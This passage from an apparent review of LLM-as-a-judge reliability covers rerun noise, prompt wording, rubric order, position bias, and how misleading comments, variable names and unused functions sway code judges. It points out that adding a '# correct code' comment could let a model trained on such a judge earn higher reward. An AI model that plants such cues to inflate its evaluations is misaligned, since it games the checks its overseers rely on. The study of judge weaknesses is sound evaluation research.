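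These differences affect only the last digits, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that they can change the chosen token when the top two are almost equally probable. The model then continues from a different text, and its explanation may lead to a different verdict. Ayyagari did not test this mechanism, but it is consistent with Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's earlier finding (2024) that judges running on local computers did not vary at all at temperature zero.

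### Reruns on mathematics and code

The best evidence on reruns for logical tasks comes from *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026). Yorke used 253 coding prompts and 247 mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard 2.0, and kept one answer from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini for each prompt. A fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero judged each pair in both orders, choosing one of five verdicts from much better to much worse. Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini. Every run covers both orders, so differences between runs cannot come from changes in answer order.

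Yorke ran the default prompt three times on the same day. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score was 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average two runs gave different outcomes on 21.2% of the prompts. Only 2.0% were reversals between a win and a loss. The rest moved into or out of a tie.

The total barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 against. Most of these changes were worth half a win. If each change is worth half a win and its direction is random, the net effect of 105 changes is typically about 0.5 × √105 ≈ 5 wins, or one point out of 100 on a benchmark of 500 prompts.

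Reruns changed the outcome most often in close calls. When the judge had rated the two answers exactly equal in another run, a rerun changed the outcome 43% of the time, compared with about 5% when it had strongly preferred one. Yorke had chosen two models with nearly equal scores, which made close calls common. This and the use of two verdicts per outcome may explain why her rate is so much higher than Ayyagari's. She also suspects that the output format raised the rate, because it fell to between 2% and 7% when the judge returned only a verdict without reasoning. A long explanation gives the model more chances to pick a different token, but Yorke did not test whether this is the cause.

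Mathematics and code were about equally unstable. Reruns changed 20.6% of outcomes on mathematics and 18.5% on code, averaged over the default prompt and a slight variant of it. The study included no general chat prompts for comparison, so it does not show that logical tasks are less stable than others. It also has correctness labels for only a handful of prompts. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges for software engineering, uses a similar test, giving the judge each case twice in separate sessions.

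A judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B scored each answer three times and gave the same score every time in 97.3% of cases, but its mathematics scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with human ratings. Qwen2.5-7B was less consistent, at 92.3%, but its correlation on mathematics was 0.51.

### Changing the instructions

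Rerunning the judge with the same prompt changes a fifth of the outcomes, so comparing one run of each prompt exaggerates the effect of the wording. To correct for this, Yorke ran every version of the prompt at least twice. For each pair of versions, Yorke took the share of outcomes that differed between them and subtracted the average share that changed when each was rerun. For example, a version that tells the judge to put accuracy first gave a different outcome from the default in 26.9% of cases. Reruns changed 21.2% of outcomes with the default and 19.3% with the new version, which leaves an excess of about 6.7 percentage points.

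| Change to the default prompt | Change in score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes changed by a rerun | Excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Ask for the verdict alone | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Put accuracy first and ask for the verdict alone | −4.0 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

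Putting accuracy first had a surprisingly small effect for mathematics and code, where accuracy matters most. Asking for the verdict alone had a much larger effect, mainly because it raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. Only 4% of outcomes reversed completely. Ties probably increased because the judge cannot tell the answers apart without working through them, but that prompt also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, which may have contributed.

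Describing the task as coding assistance changed 5.5 percentage points more outcomes than reruns did on the mathematics prompts, where the description was false. On the coding prompts, where it was true, its effect was too small to distinguish from that of a rerun. Only 26.4% of prompts kept the same outcome across all eight versions and 17 runs.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different drawback of removing the reasoning. When judges had to give the verdict directly, the scores they gave to individual answers generally agreed less often with their choices between pairs of answers. This is compatible with Yorke's results, because a judge can be almost perfectly consistent across reruns within each format and still prefer different answers in the two formats.

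Yagubyan tested a change closer to rewording. One prompt began by calling the model an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and think step by step. Ten questions and two judges gave 20 question-judge pairs, and in 5 of them the most frequent verdict across 20 runs differed between the prompts. The sample is tiny, and an instruction to think step by step is more than a change of style. There was also no second set of 20 runs for each prompt, so it is unclear how many of the five changes would have occurred without changing the prompt.

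The output format can also determine whether the judge gives a readable verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses had no readable verdict because the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. These failures almost disappeared when the software forced the model to fill in a fixed verdict field.

### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

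When a judge marks one answer at a time, the prompt often includes a rubric describing what each mark means. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues started with a prompt that describes marks 1 to 5 in ascending order, then changed one feature at a time while keeping the answers the same. They reversed or shuffled the descriptions, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer labelled with a mark. The table shows the percentage of marks that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers to varied questions.

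| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the marks from 5 down to 1 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
| List the marks in random order | 22.6 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Use the letters E to A | 18.2 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
| Use Roman numerals | 16.5 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Add a reference answer worth 5 | 45.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 35.4 |

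Most changes were small. When Li, Dou and colleagues reversed the list, GPT-4o's marks moved by an average of 0.29 points across all answers, or about 1.2 points among the marks that changed. Other datasets had worse cases, such as MT-Bench, where using Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's marks.

Li, Dou and colleagues set the temperature to zero and did not measure how many marks would change if they reran the original prompt. Their percentages therefore include an unknown amount of rerun noise, which Yorke's results suggest could be substantial. But noise cannot easily explain the differences between rows, such as 46% for Qwen3-8B with a reversed list and 31% with letters.

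Changing the prompt can change many marks without making them agree less with human marks overall. Reversing the list changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's marks, but their rank correlation with human marks rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.52. For GPT-4o, the correlation stayed between 0.56 and 0.60 under all the changes to order and labels. The original prompt is not inherently more correct than the others, and the same answer can get a 3 under one sensible prompt and a 4 under another even when both prompts produce marks that are equally close to the human marks overall.

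Reference answers are different because they give the judge new information. A reference worth full marks changed more of GPT-4o's marks than any other addition or rearrangement in the table, and it brought the judges' marks closer to the human ones. References labelled 1 to 4 helped less, and with them DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give marks close to the label, as if it were a hint about the right mark.

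All four datasets consist largely of general text. MT-Bench contains some mathematics and code, but Li, Dou and colleagues do not report those questions separately. The results do not show whether reversing the order of the rubric would change the marks for a proof or a program. For mathematics, the main evidence on reference answers is still Zheng and colleagues' test on ten questions.

### The grading scale

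Changing the range of marks should also be harmless. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They allowed fractions on every scale, so a longer scale did not permit finer distinctions. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one set is consistently higher.

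Agreement between the average student mark and the average model mark was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Agreement varied far more between tasks than between scales.

| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxic language (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
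| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

These data fall well short of supporting a recommendation to use 0–5 everywhere. Each task has only 25 items, so the differences between scales within a row are weak evidence, and the best scale varies from row to row. The model also mattered more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the students ranged from 0.596 for Mistral-7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

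None of the six tasks is dedicated to mathematics or code. The marking scale made little difference in He et al.'s tests on JudgeBench, which includes both. But those tests only check whether the correct answer gets the higher mark, so they could miss a judge that starts giving both answers higher marks. A user who passes every solution marked 4 or above would then pass more solutions.

### Three prompts for grading the same proofs

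Ospanov and colleagues compared three grading prompts from earlier projects (MathArena, ProofGrader and ProofAutoGrader) on full mathematical proofs. Four judges marked the same 48 olympiad solutions once with each prompt, always with the reference solution and the marking scheme. The table shows their agreement with the expert marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

| Grading prompt | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Kimi-K2.5 |
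|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofGrader | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| MathArena | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| ProofAutoGrader | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Changing the prompt shifted DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa by 0.12, but the other judges' by only 0.04 or 0.05. The differences between judges were much larger. With each prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa was at least 0.33 higher than Kimi-K2.5's, and the four judges ranked in the same order with all three prompts.

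Each result comes from a single run on only 48 solutions, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily disappear on a rerun. But the three prompts ranked in the same order for all four judges, which random variation between runs would be unlikely to produce. The difference between ProofGrader and ProofAutoGrader is therefore probably real for these solutions, though another set of problems could favour another prompt.

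### What a small lead on a leaderboard can mean

Leaderboards usually rank models by their average score from one run with one prompt. In Yorke's three default runs, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. Its score moved by only about a point, but several neighbouring models were within about two points of it. A one-point lead on 500 mathematics and code prompts can therefore come from variation between runs alone.

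More reruns would not settle every close ranking, because the limited number of questions in a benchmark also creates uncertainty. In Ayyagari's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in the top three and the top five in all ten runs. Even so, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models, depending on the benchmark, were too small to establish which model was better. Ayyagari traced this mostly to the choice of questions, so even a perfectly repeatable judge would need more questions to separate these models. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less stable overall, and the membership of their top three or top five differed in about half of all pairs of runs.

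*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that rerun noise was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other, and advises reading its ranking as broad tiers. Its tasks are general text, but the advice applies to any leaderboard with gaps this small relative to the noise.

How much the prompt's wording affects a ranking is less clear. In Yorke's study, asking for the verdict alone lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by four points. The ranking would stay the same if this change lowered every model's score by a similar amount, but the study covered only one pair of models, so it cannot show whether that would happen.

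A ranking that stays the same when one judge is rerun can change under a different judge. In an earlier experiment, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. GPT-4.1 mini's score moved by only 0.2 points, but 38% of the individual outcomes changed. Ayyagari started with 15 expected rankings, each between two models, based mostly on how companies position their own products and on public leaderboards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of them in every run, but only 8 held in every run of every judge that tested them.

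## Does the order of the two answers matter?

In pairwise judging, swapping the order of the two answers can change the verdict even if the rest of the prompt stays the same. The size of this effect varies widely between judges. On mathematics and code, it seems to depend more on whether the judge can work out which answer is right than on the subject.

### How a swap test works

In a swap test, the user asks the judge to compare two answers, then asks again in a new session with the answers in the opposite order. With the two leap-year functions from the first section, and ignoring declared ties, there are four possible results:

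| Choice when the faulty function comes first | Choice when the correct function comes first | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The correct function wins |
| Faulty | Faulty | The faulty function wins |
| Faulty | Correct | Tie (the judge picked the first answer twice) |
| Correct | Faulty | Tie (the judge picked the second answer twice) |

Zheng and colleagues count an answer as the winner only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and they treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. They also describe a method that asks the judge only once, with the order chosen at random. Over many questions, this stops position bias from favouring one model, but any individual verdict may still depend on the order.

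Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, so choosing the best of ten answers by comparing every pair takes 90 calls instead of 45. It also leaves fewer winners if conflicting verdicts count as ties. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of very similar answers from GPT-3.5, it picked the same answer in both orders only 65% of the time, so the other 35% would become ties. A tie is reasonable for two similar chat replies, but when only one of two programs works, it shows only that the judge could not settle the question.

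Asking the judge to ignore the order does little. GPT-4's consistency was 65.0% with the default prompt, which includes that instruction, and 62.5% with a shorter prompt that omits both the instruction and the request for an explanation. Adding three examples of good judgments raised consistency to 77.5%, but GPT-4's agreement with human voters stayed about the same.

Some verdicts change on a rerun even when the answers stay in the same order. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtract the share of verdicts that change on a rerun from the share that change when the answers are swapped, much as Yorke did for reworded prompts.

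Some researchers average the results from the two orders instead of declaring ties. This treats both answers equally, but it can understate a judge's ability to tell them apart. Suppose a judge would pick the better answer 73% of the time if position had no effect. With a strong preference for the first answer, it might pick the better one 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 61%. *OSCAR* (2026) corrects for this by estimating each judge's position bias separately. In its data, averaging alone gave an estimate of Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity to quality differences that was 54% of the corrected value.

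### Mathematics and code were the most stable subjects in 2023

Zheng and colleagues also broke down their swap results by type of question. The table gives percentages for MT-Bench.

| Category | Same answer in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 86 | 4 | 10 |
| Coding | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| Extraction | 78 | 12 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 76 | 20 | 4 |
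| Role play | 68 | 30 | 2 |
| Science and technology | 44 | 54 | 2 |
| Writing | 42 | 46 | 12 |
| Humanities | 36 | 60 | 4 |

Judges were about twice as consistent on mathematics and coding as on writing when the order of the two answers was swapped. This contradicts the claim that holistic judging is especially unstable in logic-intensive fields, at least for instability caused by answer order. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake in both orders.

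A likely reason for the difference between subjects is that a mathematics answer is usually right or wrong, while two travel blog posts may be equally good. If order matters mainly when the judge has no other clear reason to prefer one answer, it should matter most when the answers are similar in quality. It should also matter on hard problems that the judge cannot solve, even if an expert would easily see that one answer is wrong.

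### Do close answers cause the problem?

Zheng and colleagues tested the first of these predictions by having GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models. GPT-4 was consistent in 67.5% of comparisons with Claude-v1, which is similar in strength to GPT-3.5, 73.8% with the weaker Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% with the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale, with 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks. Judges were more consistent when one model was clearly better than the other, although there were many exceptions. The length of the prompt made little difference. However, they measured the quality gap with the judges' own verdicts:

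win rate = (consistent wins + ½ × (consistent ties + contradictory verdicts)) / all pairs

quality gap = |win rate − ½|

Contradictory verdicts count as half a win, so they pull the win rate towards one half. A judge that contradicts itself on 60% of pairs can only produce a win rate between 30% and 70%, so its measured gap cannot exceed 0.2. The formula therefore accounts for part of the relationship between consistency and the gap. It does not explain why consistency was low when the gap was small, because a fully consistent judge could also produce no gap by preferring each model on half of the questions.

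*Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) avoids this circularity by using review scores as a separate measure of quality for the research papers being compared. Verdicts were more consistent after a swap when the two papers' scores were further apart, but the effect was weak. Closeness in quality therefore explains some of the variation but leaves much of it unexplained.

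### Whether the judge can find the right answer

The second prediction is the important one for mathematics and code. Norman and colleagues measured how often 17 judges changed their verdicts when the two answers were swapped, both on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is right. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed for nine of the judges.

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Changed after a swap, MT-Bench | Changed after a swap, JudgeBench |
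|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5 | 18.9 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.7 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6 | 12.7 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.6 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1 | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Over all 17 judges, the average rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, but the figure fell for four of them, including the two most accurate. This fits the explanation, because a pair with one right answer is easy to judge only if the judge can solve the problem. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, swapping the answers changed the verdict about as rarely as rerunning the same comparison did.

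Across the 17 judges, the correlation between accuracy on JudgeBench and the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped is about −0.9. Some of this is inevitable, since a judge that picks different answers in the two orders must be wrong in one of them. But the ability to solve the problem is not the only factor. GPT-5.4-mini was only two points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini but changed its verdict half as often.

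The same figures give a rough estimate of how many errors a swap test can catch. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on about 32% of pairs. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 38% of pairs, and since each of those pairs produces one right verdict and one wrong one, they account for about 19 percentage points of the error rate. That leaves about 13% of pairs on which it was wrong in both orders. GPT-5.4 was wrong on 19% of pairs. Order accounts for about 5 points of that, leaving about 14%. These estimates ignore ties and combine results from separate runs. Still, they suggest that GPT-5.4 made fewer errors mainly because it was less sensitive to order, and that a swap test would miss errors on about one pair in seven for either judge.

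Norman and colleagues turned off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so some of these judges might do better in ordinary use. They also did not separate mathematics from the other JudgeBench subjects.

### Moving the correct program

Jiang and colleagues used CodeJudgeBench, the set of pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution, to compare each judge's accuracy when the correct solution came first with its accuracy when it came second. The difference was as large as 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second position in code generation, code repair and test generation. Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the correct solution came first in code generation, but when it came second in code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

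All four are reasoning models, so a long chain of thought does not by itself remove position bias, even though reasoning models have much higher accuracy on CodeJudgeBench. Shi and colleagues' results for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, support this conclusion. On MT-Bench, o1-mini was 76% consistent, the same as GPT-4o and below GPT-4 at 82%. On DevBench, it was 84% consistent, against 80% for GPT-4o and 83% for GPT-4.

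A difference in accuracy between the two orders can also understate how often order changes the verdict. If a judge picks whichever program comes first on some pairs and whichever comes second on others, the two effects partly cancel. In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics results, for example, 14% of verdicts depended on order, but preferring the first answer in 4% of cases and the second in 10% would shift accuracy by only 6 points.

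Position bias is especially harmful when a judge chooses from several programs, because the correct one has to win every comparison. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate on pairs of programs, at 72.9% and 72.4%. When a correct program by Gemini 2.5 Pro had to beat every incorrect one in a set of five, AceReason identified 30% of the correct programs and Qwen3-14B 37%. Jiang and colleagues attribute AceReason's worse result to its position bias.

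They also divided the pairs into easy, medium and hard ones. On code generation, QwQ-32B was 99% accurate on easy pairs and 49% accurate on hard ones, about what a judge would score if order decided every verdict or if it guessed at random. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 95% to 37%. Order alone cannot explain a result so far below 50%. To average 37% over both orders, the judge must have picked the wrong program both times on at least 27% of the hard pairs.

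These low scores are partly a result of how Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty, since they called a pair hard if many strong judges got it wrong. But the scores also show a limit to the explanation that order matters when a judge has no clear preference. A judge that misreads a subtle bug may clearly prefer the wrong answer and choose it in either order, so hard problems can produce stable wrong verdicts as well as unstable ones.

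### A study of code whose consistency figures do not add up

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report much worse consistency on code in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* They used 150 pairs of answers for each of three tasks: translating code between programming languages, generating code from a description, and summarising code. Two experts marked every answer from 1 to 5, and a pair counted as a tie if the two answers' average marks differed by less than half a point. The judges could also declare a tie, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

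The table shows accuracy followed by "agreement after reversal", both in per cent. G-Eval combines 20 GPT-4o verdicts on each pair, and BatchEval has GPT-4o judge in batches over several rounds.

| Judge | Translation | Generation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one run | 57.3 / 13.3 | 49.3 / 13.3 | 25.0 / 16.0 |
| G-Eval | 64.7 / 17.3 | 54.7 / 15.3 | 34.3 / 32.7 |
| BatchEval | 65.3 / 21.3 | 52.7 / 24.0 | 36.3 / 38.0 |
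| Prometheus 2 | 33.7 / 35.3 | 37.7 / 31.3 | 42.0 / 26.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 36.0 / 78.7 | 34.7 / 72.7 | 31.7 / 56.0 |

If the accuracy figures cover both orders, as they appear to, Wang, Guo and colleagues cannot be right to conclude that even the most accurate judges usually contradict themselves when the answers are swapped. At most one of two contradictory verdicts on a pair can be correct. If BatchEval gave the same verdict in both orders on only 21.3% of translation pairs, its accuracy could not exceed 21.3 + 78.7/2 = 60.7%, but the reported figure is 65.3%. For G-Eval, the limit would be 58.7% and the reported figure is 64.7%.

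One possible explanation is that their measure compares the labels "first" and "second", not the answers themselves. A judge that reliably picks the same answer would then score low, because its label changes when the answers are swapped. Llama-2-13B's 78.7% would mean that it usually picked the same position, which fits its near-random accuracy. The judges were still more accurate on code translation than on summaries, but the agreement figures are not good evidence that strong judges are inconsistent on code.

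### Recent judges

Lukassen and colleagues tested five LLM judges released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 439 questions that range from code to role play. The judges hardly changed their verdicts when the two answers were swapped. The study also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text, and all eight showed position bias. Some of these eight are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the five LLM judges. Writing an explanation first may therefore reduce position bias, but the modified models were also trained differently.

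Some models still in use do not show this improvement. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself on 908 comparisons of text summaries, picking whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 142, with a much weaker preference for the second position. Small models can be worse. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, swapping the answers made Llama3-8B inconsistent on 76% of 1,120 pairs. Random choices would be inconsistent on 50% of pairs, or 67% if ties were a third equally likely option, so order must have influenced many of its verdicts.

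Few measurements from 2026 isolate mathematics. Lukassen and colleagues used mathematics problems to test other biases, but their position test combines all subjects. The low rates for the strongest judges on JudgeBench, which is partly mathematical, suggest that order now has little effect on problems those judges can solve. For harder mathematics, especially proofs, this is only an inference from benchmarks that mix subjects.

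## Do length, comments and style sway the judge?

Swapping two answers leaves both of them intact. Researchers also test judges by changing how an answer looks without changing whether it is right. Two words are enough to run such a test on the faulty leap-year function from the first section:

```
# correct code
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Python ignores everything after the # sign, so the function still gives the wrong answer for 1900. But the judge reads the comment, and many judges then become more likely to pass the code.

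### Six changes that do not affect what a program does

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran this kind of test on programs that people had submitted to beginners' contests on the website AtCoder. They took 200 problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, which gave 2,000 programs. They removed all the original comments and then made six changes, one at a time:

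- add the comment "correct code";
- add a comment that credits the program to an expert;
- add a comment that credits it to a beginner;
- add two or three comments that describe the program wrongly;
- replace every variable name with 24 random letters;
- add a function that the program never uses.

The judge saw the problem and one program, reasoned briefly, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The table averages the results for each of the five languages. In the top row, the first number in each cell is the percentage of correct programs that the judge accepted, and the second is the percentage of incorrect programs that it rejected. The other rows show how many percentage points each change added to or took from those rates.

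| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 / 59.5 | 79.7 / 65.2 | 66.0 / 79.4 | 52.6 / 79.2 |
| "Correct code" | +6.3 / −11.0 | +8.4 / −9.9 | +16.2 / −16.8 | +26.8 / −22.5 |
| Expert author | +1.3 / −2.1 | +1.2 / −0.3 | −1.8 / +0.2 | −2.1 / +1.1 |
| Beginner author | −5.2 / +6.3 | −3.0 / +4.0 | −12.4 / +6.2 | −1.5 / +0.8 |
| Wrong description | −24.5 / +17.2 | −15.5 / +9.4 | −17.5 / +5.8 | −27.4 / +10.8 |
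| Random variable names | −0.3 / −4.5 | +3.8 / −7.2 | +5.3 / −10.0 | 0.0 / −2.3 |
| One unused function | −4.3 / +1.0 | +3.6 / −2.4 | −0.1 / −2.1 | −2.4 / −2.6 |

Wrong descriptions lowered acceptance of correct programs the most. In Java, GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of correct programs without comments but only 59.8% of those with wrong descriptions. It also rejected more incorrect programs, 78.5% instead of 63.3%. In one example from Moon and colleagues, the judge took the false description as fact and used it to argue that a correct program was wrong. A human reviewer might also object to false comments, but the prompt asked only whether the code did what the task required.

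The comment "correct code" made all four judges accept more programs, both correct and incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate rose from 66% to 82% for correct programs and from 21% to 37% for incorrect ones. These effects cancelled out, so its overall accuracy stayed between 72% and 73%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose by about two points, because it had been rejecting nearly half of the correct programs. The comment seems to change how readily these judges accept programs much more than it changes their ability to tell good programs from bad ones. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss this effect, yet a model trained on such a judge's verdicts could get a higher reward by adding the comment to its code.

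Claiming that the code was right did not always have much effect on the judges. Most of the expert comments also made this claim (one said that the code "guarantees a correct solution"), but they moved the average rates by at most about two points. Moon and colleagues do not explain why two blunt words had a much larger effect. The comments about beginners also had larger effects than the expert comments, but nearly all of them warned that the code might contain errors, so it is unclear whether the author's inexperience or the warning was responsible.

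Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust, partly because the wrong descriptions moved GPT-4o's verdicts further than GPT-4o-mini's, and Llama 3.1 70B's further than the 8B version's. Comparing the drops in percentage points is unfair to the larger models, because Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 21% of correct programs to begin with and so could lose at most 21 points. With the wrong descriptions it accepted 4.5%, losing more than three quarters of the programs it had accepted, while GPT-4o lost a little over a quarter.

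Comments also swayed models trained specially for code. When Python programs included the comment "correct code", CodeLlama-34B accepted every correct program and 98% of the incorrect ones. Without the comment, it accepted 79% of the incorrect ones.

### Renamed variables and unused functions

Random variable names lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points for all four judges in the table, a smaller effect than that of the most damaging comments. The loss came mainly from incorrect programs that the judges no longer rejected.

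In a further test on the Python programs, Moon and colleagues found that one-letter names made Gemini 2.0 Flash stricter, while names of two or more random letters made it more lenient. The leniency grew with the length of the names, up to 48 letters. They suggest that the judge treats long names as a sign of sophistication.

A simpler explanation may be that meaningful names help a judge find bugs. If a variable called `total_sum` holds something other than a sum, the mistake is easier to notice than if the name were a string of random letters. A judge that finds no bug will tend to accept the program, so random names would lead it to accept more programs, both correct and incorrect, as happened. In one printed example of an incorrect program with renamed variables, the judge's reasoning was wrong, whereas with the "correct code" and expert comments it reasoned soundly but gave a verdict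 that did not follow. However, this explanation does not account for the strictness with one-letter names.

Variable names can also mislead a model directly. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) gave models programs whose variable names suggested the wrong meaning, and identified such names as a fairly consistent cause of confident misreadings. The study tested how well models understood programs rather than how well they judged them, but a judge that misunderstands a program is unlikely to grade it well.

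Unused functions test a kind of length bias, because they make a program longer without improving it. A single unused function had no consistent effect. GPT-4o accepted fewer correct programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed. Moon and colleagues then gave Gemini several unused functions at once, again in Python:

| Unused functions added | Average length of correct programs | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
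|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 327 | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 558 | 81.6% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 579 | 82.8% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 981 | 85.0% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 1,463 | 88.2% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 1,938 | 89.3% | 46.7% |

With eight unused functions, the programs were about six times as long, and Gemini accepted more than half of the incorrect ones. This may reflect verbosity bias, but it may also reflect the growing amount of good code around the faulty part, since each added function came from a correct solution to another problem. Padding the programs with meaningless text of the same length would separate these explanations. The result also comes from one judge and one language, and adding a single function had mixed effects, so other judges may not favour long programs.

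### Writing test cases first

If comments distract a judge from what the code does, making the judge work through examples might help. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test cases from the problem statement alone, then gave it the tests and the program and told it to trace what the code would do with each input.

The tests protected the judge fairly well against wrong descriptions, which lowered its acceptance of correct Python programs by 3.3 points, compared with 10.8 with the original prompt. The comment "correct code" still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, almost as much as before, and lowered rejection of incorrect ones by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 before.

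The tests also made the judge less accurate on unchanged programs. Its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, and it accepted only 63.8% of the correct programs, down from 79.7%. This is likely because it never ran the tests. It had to predict the correct output for each input and then work out what the program would output, and a mistake in either step could make a correct program appear to fail. Running the program would remove the second source of error, and comments could not affect the program's output.

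Moon and colleagues first published their study in May 2025, using only judges released in early 2025 or before. Reasoning models now judge code far more accurately, so they may also be less easily swayed. No one seems to have published a repeat of the six tests on newer judges, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

### Labels that describe an answer

Moon and colleagues put their comments inside the program, while Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, in *Bias in the Loop* (April 2026), put notes about the two answers in the judge's prompt. They used the pairs from all three tasks in CodeJudgeBench and tested the effects of answer order and eleven kinds of note. The favourable or distinctive description always went to the first answer, which was correct in one set of runs and incorrect in the other.

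They say they applied the cues by attaching material to the first answer, such as a reasoning trace or a long note defending the code, but the prompts they print contain only labels. For "verbosity", the prompt describes Assistant A's response as extended and highly detailed, and Assistant B's as concise and to the point. Neither answer changes, and the description may be false. This measures how far a description sways the judge toward or away from an answer, which is different from a preference for longer answers.

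The table gives accuracy on code generation, in per cent, for the two open models they tested.

| Description of the first answer | Qwen3-4B, correct answer first | Qwen3-4B, correct answer second | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 75.4 | 61.0 | 44.3 |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4 | 66.9 | 92.6 | 8.4 |
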